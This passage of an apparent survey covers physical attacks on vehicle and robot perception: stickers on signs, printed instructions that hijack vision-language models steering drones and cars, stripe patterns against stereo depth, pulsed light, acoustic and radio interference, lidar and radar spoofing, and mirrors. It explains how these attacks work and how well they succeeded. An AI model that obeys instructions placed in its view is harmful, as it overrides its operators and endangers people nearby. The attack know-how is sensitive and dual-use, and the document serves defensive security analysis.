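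Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that had already worked on models other than those used to compute them. RP2 is the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. SIB comes from *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) and FTE from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two substitute detectors and printed the results as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

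The researchers drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Sign | Successful attacks | Remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
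| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, one using RP2 and the other SIB, and both worked on all three drives. FTE failed in every test, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of their results.

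They compare the 6.67% with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but the two figures measure different things. The 51.6% comes from model outputs on images, while the 6.67% is the share of combinations of attack, car and sign in which the display failed during a drive.

Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that worked on 60% of drives would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that the system gets many chances to see the sign on each drive, so a few more runs would probably change little. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate counts all the cars the five brands sold, but the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands, so "at least" is too strong.

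The last column of the table comes from a second experiment. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software usually keeps a detection for three seconds at most. The three cars apparently stored the sign with its position and cleared it only after passing that position.

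Memory of this kind makes hiding attacks much harder to carry out, because detecting the sign once can be enough to defeat them. Wang and colleagues consider it a possible major reason for the low success rate. It cannot be the only reason, since Car 1 had no such memory and still resisted all six attacks, while the only car that failed did have it. Differences between the commercial models and the substitutes may matter just as much.

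The low speed probably also made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had far longer than usual to capture one clear view.

### From frames to encounters

Suppose an attack fools the model in each frame with probability 0.8, and that the frames are independent of one another. The probability that it fools ten frames in a row is

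0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. If the car remembers a sign after a single correct frame, an attack that "works 80% of the time" hides the sign on only one approach in nine.

Memory has the opposite effect in a phantom-object attack, because the false sign only has to appear once. If the attack succeeds in 20% of frames, the chance of at least one success in ten frames is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a formula. They divide the distance *d* over which a car can normally detect the sign into *n* bands and measure the share of frames *aᵢ* in which the attack succeeds in each band. If the car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign, it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so. A hiding attack must succeed at every one of them:

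Hiding success per encounter = Π *aᵢ*^(*d*/(*nvt*)), multiplied over all *n* bands

For a phantom sign that appears in a share *bᵢ* of frames, the corresponding rate is 1 − Π (1 − *bᵢ*)^(*d*/(*nvt*)). Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to measurements of printed stop signs on academic models whose weights the attacker knew:

| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
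| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average of frames | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate per encounter | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 works almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but fails in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, a range every approaching car must pass through. Expectation over transformation does little to prevent this because it minimises an average, which can stay low despite poor results at one range if results at the others are good enough.

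The estimates depend heavily on *t*. Wang and colleagues know only that it is one second or less for the cars with a memory, and they averaged over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and over three driving speeds. Putting the RP2 figures into the formula at 25 mph gives about 10.5% if memorising takes a full second and 1.1% if it takes half a second.

Attacks computed on one academic model and tested on six others succeed on average in 39.1% of frames, but in only an estimated 12.6% of encounters. A good part of the gap between the published rates and the results on real cars may therefore come from counting encounters instead of frames. Phantom signs do much better per encounter. SIB's version succeeds in an estimated 87.6% of encounters when the attacker knows the model and 64.2% when the attacker doesn't, although it looks weaker than SIB's hiding attack when measured per frame.

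All these calculations multiply probabilities as if the frames, or groups of frames, were independent. But at 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames show the same sign in the same light from almost the same place, so an error in one usually recurs in the next.

This dependence can push the result in either direction. Differences between drives raise the chance of an unbroken run. Suppose the pattern fools 95% of frames on four drives out of five, when the light suits it, and 20% on the fifth. The overall rate is still 80%, but the chance of fooling ten frames in a row is about 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰, or 48%, instead of the 11% expected if frames were independent.

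Differences along the approach lower the chance of fooling all ten frames if every drive goes through those differences. A pattern that always fools eight of the ten frames and never the other two also scores 80%, but never fools all ten. Without further information, a rate of 80% per frame is compatible with any rate per encounter between zero and 80%.

An attack's success also depends on how the car combines frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a vehicle to take a majority vote over several frames. With ten independent frames, their per-frame success rate of 84.8% would win such a vote about 99% of the time. If one correct frame were enough to defeat the attack, the same rate would give success only 19% of the time. Estimating the risk on the road from a published per-frame rate requires at least a breakdown by distance and the number of separate drives, because even hundreds of frames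 from two drives are evidence about only those two drives.

### Signs that a model obeys

Another kind of attack relies on the model reading text correctly, whereas those described so far make it misinterpret images. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words, and some researchers now use such models to choose actions for cars, drones and robots. If a written instruction appears in the camera's view, the model may follow it as though the operator had given it.

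Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) published an early measurement of this weakness in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*. They drew instructions onto images, and OpenAI's GPT-4V switched from its assigned task to the attacker's in 15.8% of cases. The attack required a model that was good at both reading text and following instructions.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, applied the idea to machines that act in the physical world. Their attacker can put up a sign but cannot touch the vehicle or its computers. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights, but can send it test images and knows the operator's standing instructions, which is a considerable advantage.

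The attacker designs a sign in two stages. First, a separate language model proposes short phrases, receives the results of trying them on a set of test images, and proposes more. A search program then tries combinations of phrase and colour, focusing on those that succeed most often. Since the attacker can't know which frame the vehicle will capture, the program searches for one sign that works across many images, much as expectation over transformation does.

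Burbano and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the first, a drone must make an emergency landing on the safer of two roofs, and the attacker uses a sign to try to send it to the other. The second uses DriveLM, a driving system that answers a series of questions about images from six cameras before it chooses an action. In one scene, the car has stopped for pedestrians, and the attacker uses a sign to tell it to move. The third uses CloudTrack, which searches drone footage for a described vehicle. The attacker labels an ordinary car as the police car the drone is looking for.

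The target models were GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. The table gives the share of images for which the model produced the attacker's chosen answer. The figures in brackets give the share for the same task without a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, images used in the design | GPT-4o, new images | InternVL2.5, images used in the design | InternVL2.5, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
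| Drone landing | 68.1% (0%) | 71.4% (0%) | 66.4% (15.5%) | 52.2% (21.9%) |
| Driving | 81.8% (6.2%) | 81.9% (2.1%) | 54.7% (29.4%) | 51.3% (33.1%) |
| Vehicle search | 95.5% (0%) | 95.5% (0%) | 92.5% (14.5%) | 66.5% (15.0%) |

The well-known rates of 68.1% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for vehicle search are for GPT-4o on images that the search had already used. They held up on new images. The paper's later analysis gives different rates for the full attack (72.75%, 84.2% and 92%), so differences of a few points mean little. InternVL2.5 was wrong often enough without a sign that its attack rates overstate the sign's effect. On new driving images, the sign raised its share of wrong answers by only 18 percentage points.

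The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase succeeded 6.3% of the time even with optimised colours. Good phrases in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and the full method 72.75%. A sign designed for one image succeeded 84.35% of the time on that image but only 48.4% of the time on new ones.

In all these tests, a program pasted the sign into the images. Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. Without a sign, GPT-4o's answer was to go ahead in 4.3% of cases. The rate was 87.8% with a sign on the other robot and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rate was 17.4% without a sign, 54.3% with a sign on the robot and 42.1% with one beside it. One GPT-4o answer contained a warning that the car might collide if it moved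 forward, then a reference to the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

These rates are also per image. To test whole encounters, Burbano and colleagues used a flight simulator. The drone chose the safer roof on every run without a sign and the hazardous one on 92% of runs with a sign. The simulated lighting and camera angle changed during the flight, but every run followed the same flight path.

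GPT-5 and later models have superseded GPT-4o, and InternVL3 has superseded InternVL2.5, so the rates describe systems that a developer would be unlikely to choose today. The newer models may still be vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's better performance on GPT-4o to that model's skill at reading text, and its successors can presumably read at least as well. A new test would be needed to show whether they are better at distinguishing signs they should follow from those they should ignore.

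### Stripes and stereo depth

An altered surface can also make a system misjudge how far away an object is. Many robots and some vehicles estimate distance with two cameras placed side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. If *B* is the distance between the cameras, *F* their focal length in pixels and *q* the shift between the two images, the distance is

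*Z* = *F* · *B* / *q*

To find *q*, the software takes a small piece of the left image *L* and looks for the best match along the same row of the right image *R*. A simple method picks the shift with the lowest matching cost:

*C*(*q*) = Σ |*L*(*u*, *v*) − *R*(*u* − *q*, *v*)|, added up over the pixels (*u*, *v*) of the piece

This works if the piece looks like nothing else in its row. On a surface with identical stripes every *P* pixels, the right image looks the same after a shift of *P*, so *C*(*q*) and *C*(*q* + *P*) are equal and don't identify the true match. Suppose *F* = 1,000 pixels and *B* = 0.3 metres, so that an object 15 metres away produces a shift of 20 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a match one stripe too far gives 25 pixels and a distance of 12 metres, while a match one stripe short gives 15 pixels and 20 metres.

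Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models and found this weakness in all of them, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A small pattern can be enough to mislead a perception system if it is in the right place. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle instead of printing it. The system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

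The September announcement gives no success rates, and the team will present the study in November 2026. Other work suggests the effect is harder to produce on purpose than the geometry implies. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that simply repeating an optimised texture misled stereo systems in digital tests but performed poorly in physical ones, so the researchers also optimised the intervals in the pattern. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2025) also presents a physical attack on two-camera depth estimation for driving.

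Rampazzi stresses that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Her team therefore tried to correct the matching instead of training models on more examples of difficult patterns. For conventional algorithms, they added software that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from selecting a wrong depth. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, and tested their approach in simulation and on a real vehicle.

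## Interference with sensor signals

An attacker can aim light, sound or radio waves at a sensor so that its measurement is false before the software receives it. Stickers and stripes, by contrast, reach a camera as ordinary reflected light.

### How a false signal becomes a genuine reading

Sensors measure most things indirectly. The gyroscope chip in a phone or drone, for example, measures rotation through the movement of a tiny vibrating part. As in a camera, a transducer turns the physical signal into an electrical one, an amplifier enlarges it, a filter removes unwanted frequencies and a converter outputs a number.

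Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe this chain mathematically. Each component receives the signal from the previous one, mixed with some noise, and passes on a result. The sensor *S* then breaks up into *m* components, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ:

*u*ᵢ₊₁ = *s*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ)

*x* = *s*ₘ( … *s*₂(*s*₁(*u*₁, *n*₁), *n*₂) … , *n*ₘ)

Here *u*₁ is the physical signal at the transducer, *n*ᵢ the noise that enters at component *i*, and *x* the reading. Engineers have long modelled sensors this way, but they usually assume the noise is accidental. Yan and colleagues add an attacker who emits a signal *a*ᵢ aimed at component *i*. The function *h*ᵢ describes how that signal gets into the circuit, so the noise becomes *n*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ). The rest of the model stays the same.

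An ideal amplifier outputs *k*₀ + *k*₁ · (*u* + *n* + *h*(*a*)), which depends only on the sum in the brackets. If the scene contributes 20 units and the attacker 30, the output is the same as for a scene of 50 units. Later components receive this output with no record of where it came from. Yan and colleagues call this a "chain of blind trust".

A sensor reading altered by interference is still authentic in the data-security sense, because the genuine sensor produced it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write that the conversion from a physical quantity to an electrical one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". *Sensor Security* (2022) nevertheless proposes encrypting the physical signal before it reaches the transducer. That might work for a lidar, which emits its own light, but not for a camera that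 records sunlight reflected from a stop sign, because that light isn't encrypted.

The false signal can also enter through a wire inside the device, which can act as an unintended antenna, instead of through the transducer. Yan and colleagues describe an experiment in which radio waves made a microphone circuit output speech in a quiet room. The attacker may also need to get past the filter or the converter, and one way is to exploit sampling. If a converter takes 1,000 samples a second, a vibration of 990 cycles a second produces the same samples as one of 10 cycles, so a vibration far too fast to be real motion can look like slow movement. A cruder method is saturation, in which a strong signal drives a component to its maximum output and masks the real signal.

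Yan and colleagues distinguish attacks that deprive a system of usable measurements, often called jamming, from spoofing, which produces plausible but false ones. They exclude attacks that change the thing being measured. For example, pointing a hairdryer at a thermometer raises the reading because the air around the thermometer really is hot.

### Projected and pulsed light

An attacker with a projector can likewise target either the scene or the camera. Projecting a false traffic sign onto a wall changes the scene, and the camera records it correctly. The attacker can also project a pattern into the lens. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers projected false traffic signs onto a vehicle's cameras to make the vehicle treat them as real. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and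 Countermeasures* (2023) presents attacks of this kind that create objects or alter existing ones. They exploit lens flare, where stray reflections inside the lens form a faint second image, and automatic exposure, which darkens the rest of the picture when a bright light appears. An attacker who can touch the camera can also put stickers on the lens or scratch it, as He, Zhuang and colleagues discuss in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026).

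Pulsed light can interfere with cameras that expose an image row by row, as many do. If each row starts its exposure 20 microseconds after the row above, the bottom row of a 1,000-row image starts about 20 milliseconds after the top one. A lamp that flickers 100 times a second goes through two cycles in that time, so the picture can show two bright bands even if the lamp lights the whole scene evenly. The bands are sharpest when each row's exposure is short compared with one cycle of the flicker.

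An attacker who controls the flicker can choose the number and width of the bands. Keeping them in the same place from frame to frame is harder, because it requires pulses matched to the camera's frame rate. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) reviews earlier work in which such bands misled recognition models, erased objects or imitated traffic-light signals.

Their own attack, FLASH, instead targets temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which many cameras use to capture headlights and dark shadows in one picture. These cameras take several exposures of different lengths and combine them. The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and the long ones in dark areas. This works only if the lighting stays nearly constant during the sequence.

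In simplified form, suppose a pixel receives light at a rate *I* from the scene, exposure *b* lasts *T*_b, and the attacker's pulses add an amount *Q*_b. The camera can compare exposures by dividing each total by its duration:

(*I* · *T*_b + *Q*_b) / *T*_b = *I* + *Q*_b / *T*_b

Without pulses, every exposure gives *I*. If *I* is 10 units per millisecond and a pulse adds 300 units to a 20-millisecond exposure but misses a 1-millisecond one, dividing each total by its exposure time gives 25 and 10 units per millisecond. The camera has to combine these two conflicting measurements of the same scene.

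The attacker doesn't need to know when each exposure starts, because a pulse is more likely to land in a long exposure than in a short one. One sensor design cited by Domeke and colleagues pairs an exposure of 43 milliseconds with one of 0.043 milliseconds. The attacker's added light can make the picture darker, plausibly because the software discards the overexposed long exposure and keeps the short one, which contains very little light. Domeke and colleagues could not check this inside the commercial cameras, whose processing is secret.

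Bench tests of seven cameras in dim light, with the light source two metres away, compared FLASH with no added light, steady light and randomly timed flashes. "Extreme darkening" was defined as a frame losing at least 80% of its brightness relative to a comparison recording.

| Camera | Extreme darkening, compared with steady light | Extreme darkening, compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
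| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% of frames | 24.9% of frames |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

The iPhone's median brightness rose in both comparisons, so its picture alternated between too bright and nearly black. Two of the three cameras in the last row also became much brighter than under steady light. The camera without HDR lost at least half its brightness in 27.0% and 30.3% of frames, which suggests that pulsed light can disturb a picture even without HDR.

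Comparing FLASH with steady light exaggerates how much it darkened the picture. In one test of the Wyze, a surveillance camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. A frame as bright as the unlit scene would have been 84% darker than the steady-light picture, enough to count as extreme darkening. FLASH made the Wyze switch on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials, while steady light and random flashes never did. But those two controls brightened the picture, so they don't show what the camera would have done in the unlit room.

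Surrounding light weakened the attack considerably. The attack shifted the iPhone's median brightness by about 60 units in complete darkness, but at 27 lux, much dimmer than a normal office, the shift was only about 6 units and in the opposite direction. In a simulation with the source four metres away, the strongest setting darkened a night scene by 80.2% and brightened a daytime scene by 3.5%.

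Domeke and colleagues also tested a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the OpenPilot software, with the light three metres directly in front of the camera. OpenPilot's display showed a green path when the road was empty and a red one when an object was in the way, but under FLASH it showed neither. The part of the image containing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, but a pedestrian became brighter and stood out more from the background. The researchers did not observe the software's object detections or planning, so they could not tell whether a moving car would have braked.

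### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Sound can affect a camera through its stabiliser, which uses a gyroscope to measure the camera's rotation and shifts the lens or image to compensate. Sound at the right frequency moves the gyroscope's vibrating part, and the gyroscope may then report rotation while the camera is still. The stabiliser compensates for this false reading and blurs an otherwise sharp picture.

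For a small false rotation rate *ω*, a focal length of *F* pixels and an exposure time *T*, the blur is at most about

*F* · *ω* · *T*

pixels. With *F* = 1,000, a false rotation of 0.5 radians a second (about 29 degrees) and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, it is 10 pixels. A stop sign 40 metres away would be about 19 pixels wide in such a camera, so the blur would extend across half the sign. In bright daylight, with an exposure of one millisecond, the same false rotation would blur it by only half a pixel.

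Real stabilisers have a limited range of movement and may filter the gyroscope's output, so the blur could be smaller. In the experiments that Yan and colleagues review, sound disrupted the readings of some gyroscopes and steered the readings of others. A drone that relies on a disrupted gyroscope may not fly properly. These experiments support the first step of a stabiliser attack, but they don't measure how often an object detector fails on the blurred image.

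Electromagnetic interference can enter a camera's signal after the light-sensitive cells have converted light into voltages. These small voltages travel through wiring before the converter digitises them, and any voltage that interference induces in that wiring is added to the image signal. If the camera reads its rows one after another, a short burst would affect the rows being read at that moment and could leave a band of false brightness or colour.

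A lidar's electronics can also pick up electromagnetic interference. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this interference instead of laser light to manipulate a lidar's output. They report that it can get into the circuit that receives laser echoes, the sensors that monitor the device and the parts that steer its beam, even in a lidar that has undergone strict electromagnetic compatibility testing. A light filter over the receiver would not stop the interference, because it does not enter as light.

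### False distances in lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing an echo. The pulse travels to the object and back, so with the speed of light *c* and a measured time *t*, the distance is

*d* = *c* · *t* / 2

Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond. An echo from a car 30 metres away therefore returns after about 200 nanoseconds. If the lidar accepts a false pulse 66.7 nanoseconds before the real echo, it calculates

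*d* = 0.3 × (200 − 66.7) / 2 ≈ 20 metres

and places the car 10 metres too near. An error of one nanosecond shifts a point by only 15 centimetres, so an attacker who wants to draw a solid-looking object needs very precise timing.

The simplest way to create a false echo is to receive a lidar pulse and send a copy back. If the attacker is at distance *e* and waits for a time *r* before replying, the copy reaches the lidar at 2*e*/*c* + *r*, which gives

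*d* = *e* + *c* · *r* / 2

An attacker who waits for the lidar's pulse before firing can only place a false point at the attacker's own distance or beyond. To place one closer to the car, the attacker has to predict the pulse and fire before it arrives. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) traces this progression from an experiment that relayed pulses to a later one that placed false points at chosen distances, even very close to the victim. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) notes that the attacker needn't touch the lidar or interfere with its digital data.

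Hiding a real object from a lidar can be easier than adding a fake one. Strong false pulses can replace the object's real echoes, and the resulting distances don't matter as long as the points no longer form a recognisable object. An attacker can therefore send a rapid stream of pulses without knowing when the lidar fires. Some recent lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes both attacks harder.

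### Lidar attacks on a moving car

Earlier lidar experiments had reached at most 15 metres, with targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested much more realistic distances and speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at the security conference NDSS. Their equipment stood two metres from the lane on a private road and automatically kept its beam on an approaching car's lidar from about 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood ten metres from the equipment, also two metres outside the lane.

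A person drove the car past four times at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h. The attackers sent one lidar a continuous stream of pulses. Another lidar used "pulse fingerprinting", a timing pattern that helps it recognise its own echoes. The attackers sent this one pulses at a higher rate, but only while it was scanning the pedestrian, which required knowing roughly when it would do so. The researchers combined the data from the four drives at each speed and give success rates by distance band. The table shows the results at 60 km/h and how often each detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

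| Distance to the pedestrian | First lidar: attack success | First lidar: missed without attack | Fingerprinting lidar: attack success | Fingerprinting lidar: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
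| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

With the first lidar, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack, but almost never between 20 and 40 metres during one. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. A real car also travels some distance before it starts to brake, so the attack could end before the car is 20 metres from the pedestrian and still leave it too little room to stop.

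Even so, a 96% success rate within a distance band does not mean that the attack would succeed in 96% of encounters. At 60 km/h, a car travels from 30 to 20 metres away in 0.6 seconds. If the lidar made ten scans a second, four drives would yield only about 24 scans in that band, and a 96% success rate would mean that the attack failed in one of them. Depending on its software, a vehicle might ignore a single detection or start braking.

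The figures for the fingerprinting lidar are much less convincing at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack's reported success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time with no attack at all. Below 10 metres, the miss rate without an attack was also higher than the reported success rate. The clearest evidence comes from beyond 50 metres, where the detector always missed the pedestrian during an attack and never missed it otherwise. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at shorter range mainly to scans in which their equipment failed to detect the lidar's light and so sent no pulses.

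Stationary tests support the claim that fingerprinting can be overcome. Against two fingerprinting lidars, the continuous stream removed at most about 20% of the points in the chosen area, while the timed version removed 96% from one and all of them from the other. Outdoors, the timed version hid a parked car 12 metres away with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

The researchers also added a false wall to the point cloud of an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern. They injected an average of 1,016 points when the car was travelling at 60 km/h and was 20 to 30 metres from the wall. The attacker must know exactly where the lidar is scanning at each moment, but a phantom obstacle may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans.

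In these high-speed tests a person was driving, so the vehicle never acted on the false data. Sato and colleagues tested how a vehicle would act on such data using a small self-driving vehicle running the open-source software Autoware.ai. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres from an inflatable car. When the attack removed the car from the point cloud, the vehicle drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

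The team does not report how many of these runs succeeded or failed. The self-driving vehicle used the older type of lidar, not either of the two in the pedestrian tests. The experiments show that the equipment can keep a beam on a car moving at 60 km/h and that false lidar data can make a self-driving vehicle crash or stop, but no single test showed both. Other sensors might have detected the inflatable car, although Khan and colleagues have simulated an attack that combines infrared light with false lidar signals.

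The attacks demand quite different things of an attacker:

| Attack | Position | Aim | Timing and knowledge | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsed light against HDR | In view of the camera, strongest within a few metres and in the dark | Approximate | Regular pulses; no access to the camera's internal timing | Simulation, bench and parked car |
| Lidar removal with continuous pulses | Beside a straight, flat road, up to 110 m from the car | Continuous tracking | Lidar height; no scan timing | Human-driven car at up to 60 km/h; self-driving vehicle at up to 5 km/h |
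| Lidar removal with timed pulses | Same | Same | Lidar height and rough scan timing | Stationary lidars; human-driven car at up to 60 km/h |
| False wall in lidar data | Same | Same | Lidar height, exact scan pattern and current scan position | Human-driven car at 60 km/h; self-driving vehicle at up to 15 km/h |

### Mirrors and errors of position

A mirror can add or remove lidar points without emitting anything. Suppose a pulse travels *e* metres to a mirror and another *g* metres to an object. The round trip takes 2(*e* + *g*)/*c*, so the lidar calculates a distance of *e* + *g*. It times the pulse correctly but treats its path as straight, so it places the object behind the mirror. If the mirror reflects the pulse into empty space, no echo returns, and whatever stands at the mirror's location may disappear from the point cloud.

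*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to add and remove objects and tested the effects on Autoware in a driving simulator. *MirrorGuard* (2026) considers an attack in which a roadside mirror makes an approaching car brake for its own reflection or that of a parked vehicle. If the mirror faced the car squarely, the car's reflection would seem to approach at the car's own speed, like oncoming traffic. The attacker needs no electronics or synchronisation, but has to position the mirror in advance and cannot control how the car approaches.

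Mirrors lying on the ground can also make a lidar system detect a phantom object. A real object blocks the laser from reaching the road behind it, which leaves a gap in the point cloud. *Invisible but Detected* (2025) imitates this gap with reflective sheets that send the pulses away from the lidar. The sheets removed nearly all points at distances from 1 to 14 metres. In physical tests at 10 metres, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against one detector and 98% against another.

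False points can also cause a vehicle to miscalculate its own position. Many robots locate themselves by matching a lidar scan with earlier scans or a map, and the match can shift if enough points are wrong. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) studies an attack that uses a laser beside a route the attacker knows, such as that of an autonomous bus. It assumes that the vehicle locates itself by lidar alone, without satellite positioning or motion sensors, which makes the attack easier. *MirrorDrift* (2026) studies an attack with the same goal that uses moving mirrors.

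How far such an error spreads depends on the rest of the vehicle. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how lidar attacks lead to collisions and drifting. In several cases, the error spreads only if lidar dominates the sensor fusion. A removal attack leads to a collision only if the interference is also highly continuous and the object is close.

### False range and speed in radar

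Automotive radar commonly transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two shows how long the wave was travelling. If the frequency rises at a rate *κ* and the difference is *f*_d, a stationary object is at

*d* = *c* · *f*_d / (2*κ*)

A transmitter that imitates the radar's wave can create an echo with the wrong frequency difference, which the radar converts into a false distance. As with lidar, an attacker who just delays and returns the received wave can only make a phantom appear farther away than the transmitter. To make it appear closer, the attacker must predict the radar's wave or shift its frequency.

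Radar measures speed through the Doppler effect, the change in frequency caused by motion. In practice, it compares echoes from successive sweeps to separate this effect from distance. For a wavelength *λ* and a frequency change *f*_v, the speed towards or away from the radar is

*v* = *λ* · *f*_v / 2

At a wavelength of 4 millimetres, a frequency change of 5,000 cycles a second corresponds to a speed of 10 metres a second, or 36 km/h. An attacker who adds this change to a false echo can make a stationary phantom appear to move at that speed. The phantom is convincing only if its distance also changes to match its speed. If the radar shows an object approaching at 10 metres a second but staying 40 metres away for three seconds, tracking software can reasonably treat the object as suspect.

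The attacker has an advantage in signal strength. A radar echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. The attacker's signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of distance. When the distance doubles, the real echo becomes 16 times weaker and the false signal only four times weaker.

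Yan and colleagues list one study that jammed automotive radar and two that spoofed it. They record the type of failure, but not the size of the error in metres or its effect on a moving car. Their comparison therefore shows that radar accepts false signals, but it cannot be used to rank the radar attacks against those on lidar and cameras.

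## Why data-security controls accept a manipulated scene

An operator who learns that stickers can mislead a camera, or that laser pulses can mislead a lidar, will probably look first at the security measures already in place. Most of these are data-security controls, such as hashes, signatures, encryption and access rules, which protect data from unauthorised reading or change. *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, provides a convenient set of these controls to test. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* encourages owners and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the guidance.

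The guidance covers the data that organisations use to train and operate AI systems. It defines data security as protection against unauthorised discovery, access, use, modification and destruction. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign does none of these things to any data, so the guidance isn't at fault if its controls don't stop them. But the guidance does cover the frames from a working camera, because they are data used to operate a system. An operator could apply every control to those frames and wrongly conclude that the camera's input is secure.

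### One frame through the controls

Suppose stickers on a stop sign make a car's sign detector output "speed limit", and the manufacturer has followed all the guidance. The camera cryptographically signs each frame, the link to the computer is encrypted, and the computer runs the approved model.

| Control | What it checks or protects | Result for the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Where the data came from and what has happened to them since | Accepted: the record correctly gives the camera, the time and each processing step |
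| Hash | Whether two copies contain the same numbers | Accepted: the frame matches the one that left the converter |
| Digital signature | Whether the holder of a particular key signed exactly these numbers | Accepted: the genuine camera signed them |
| Trusted computing | Whether data and software stay unaltered during the calculation | Accepted: the approved model runs as intended and outputs "speed limit" |
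| Access control | Whether a person or device has permission | Accepted: the camera may supply frames, and the attacker never logs in |
| Encryption | Secrecy of the data in storage and in transit | Accepted: decryption returns the same frame |
| Anomaly removal before training | Whether a training example is statistically unusual | Not applied: the model is already trained |
| Drift monitoring | Whether inputs or accuracy change over time | Probably accepted: one sign barely affects the statistics |

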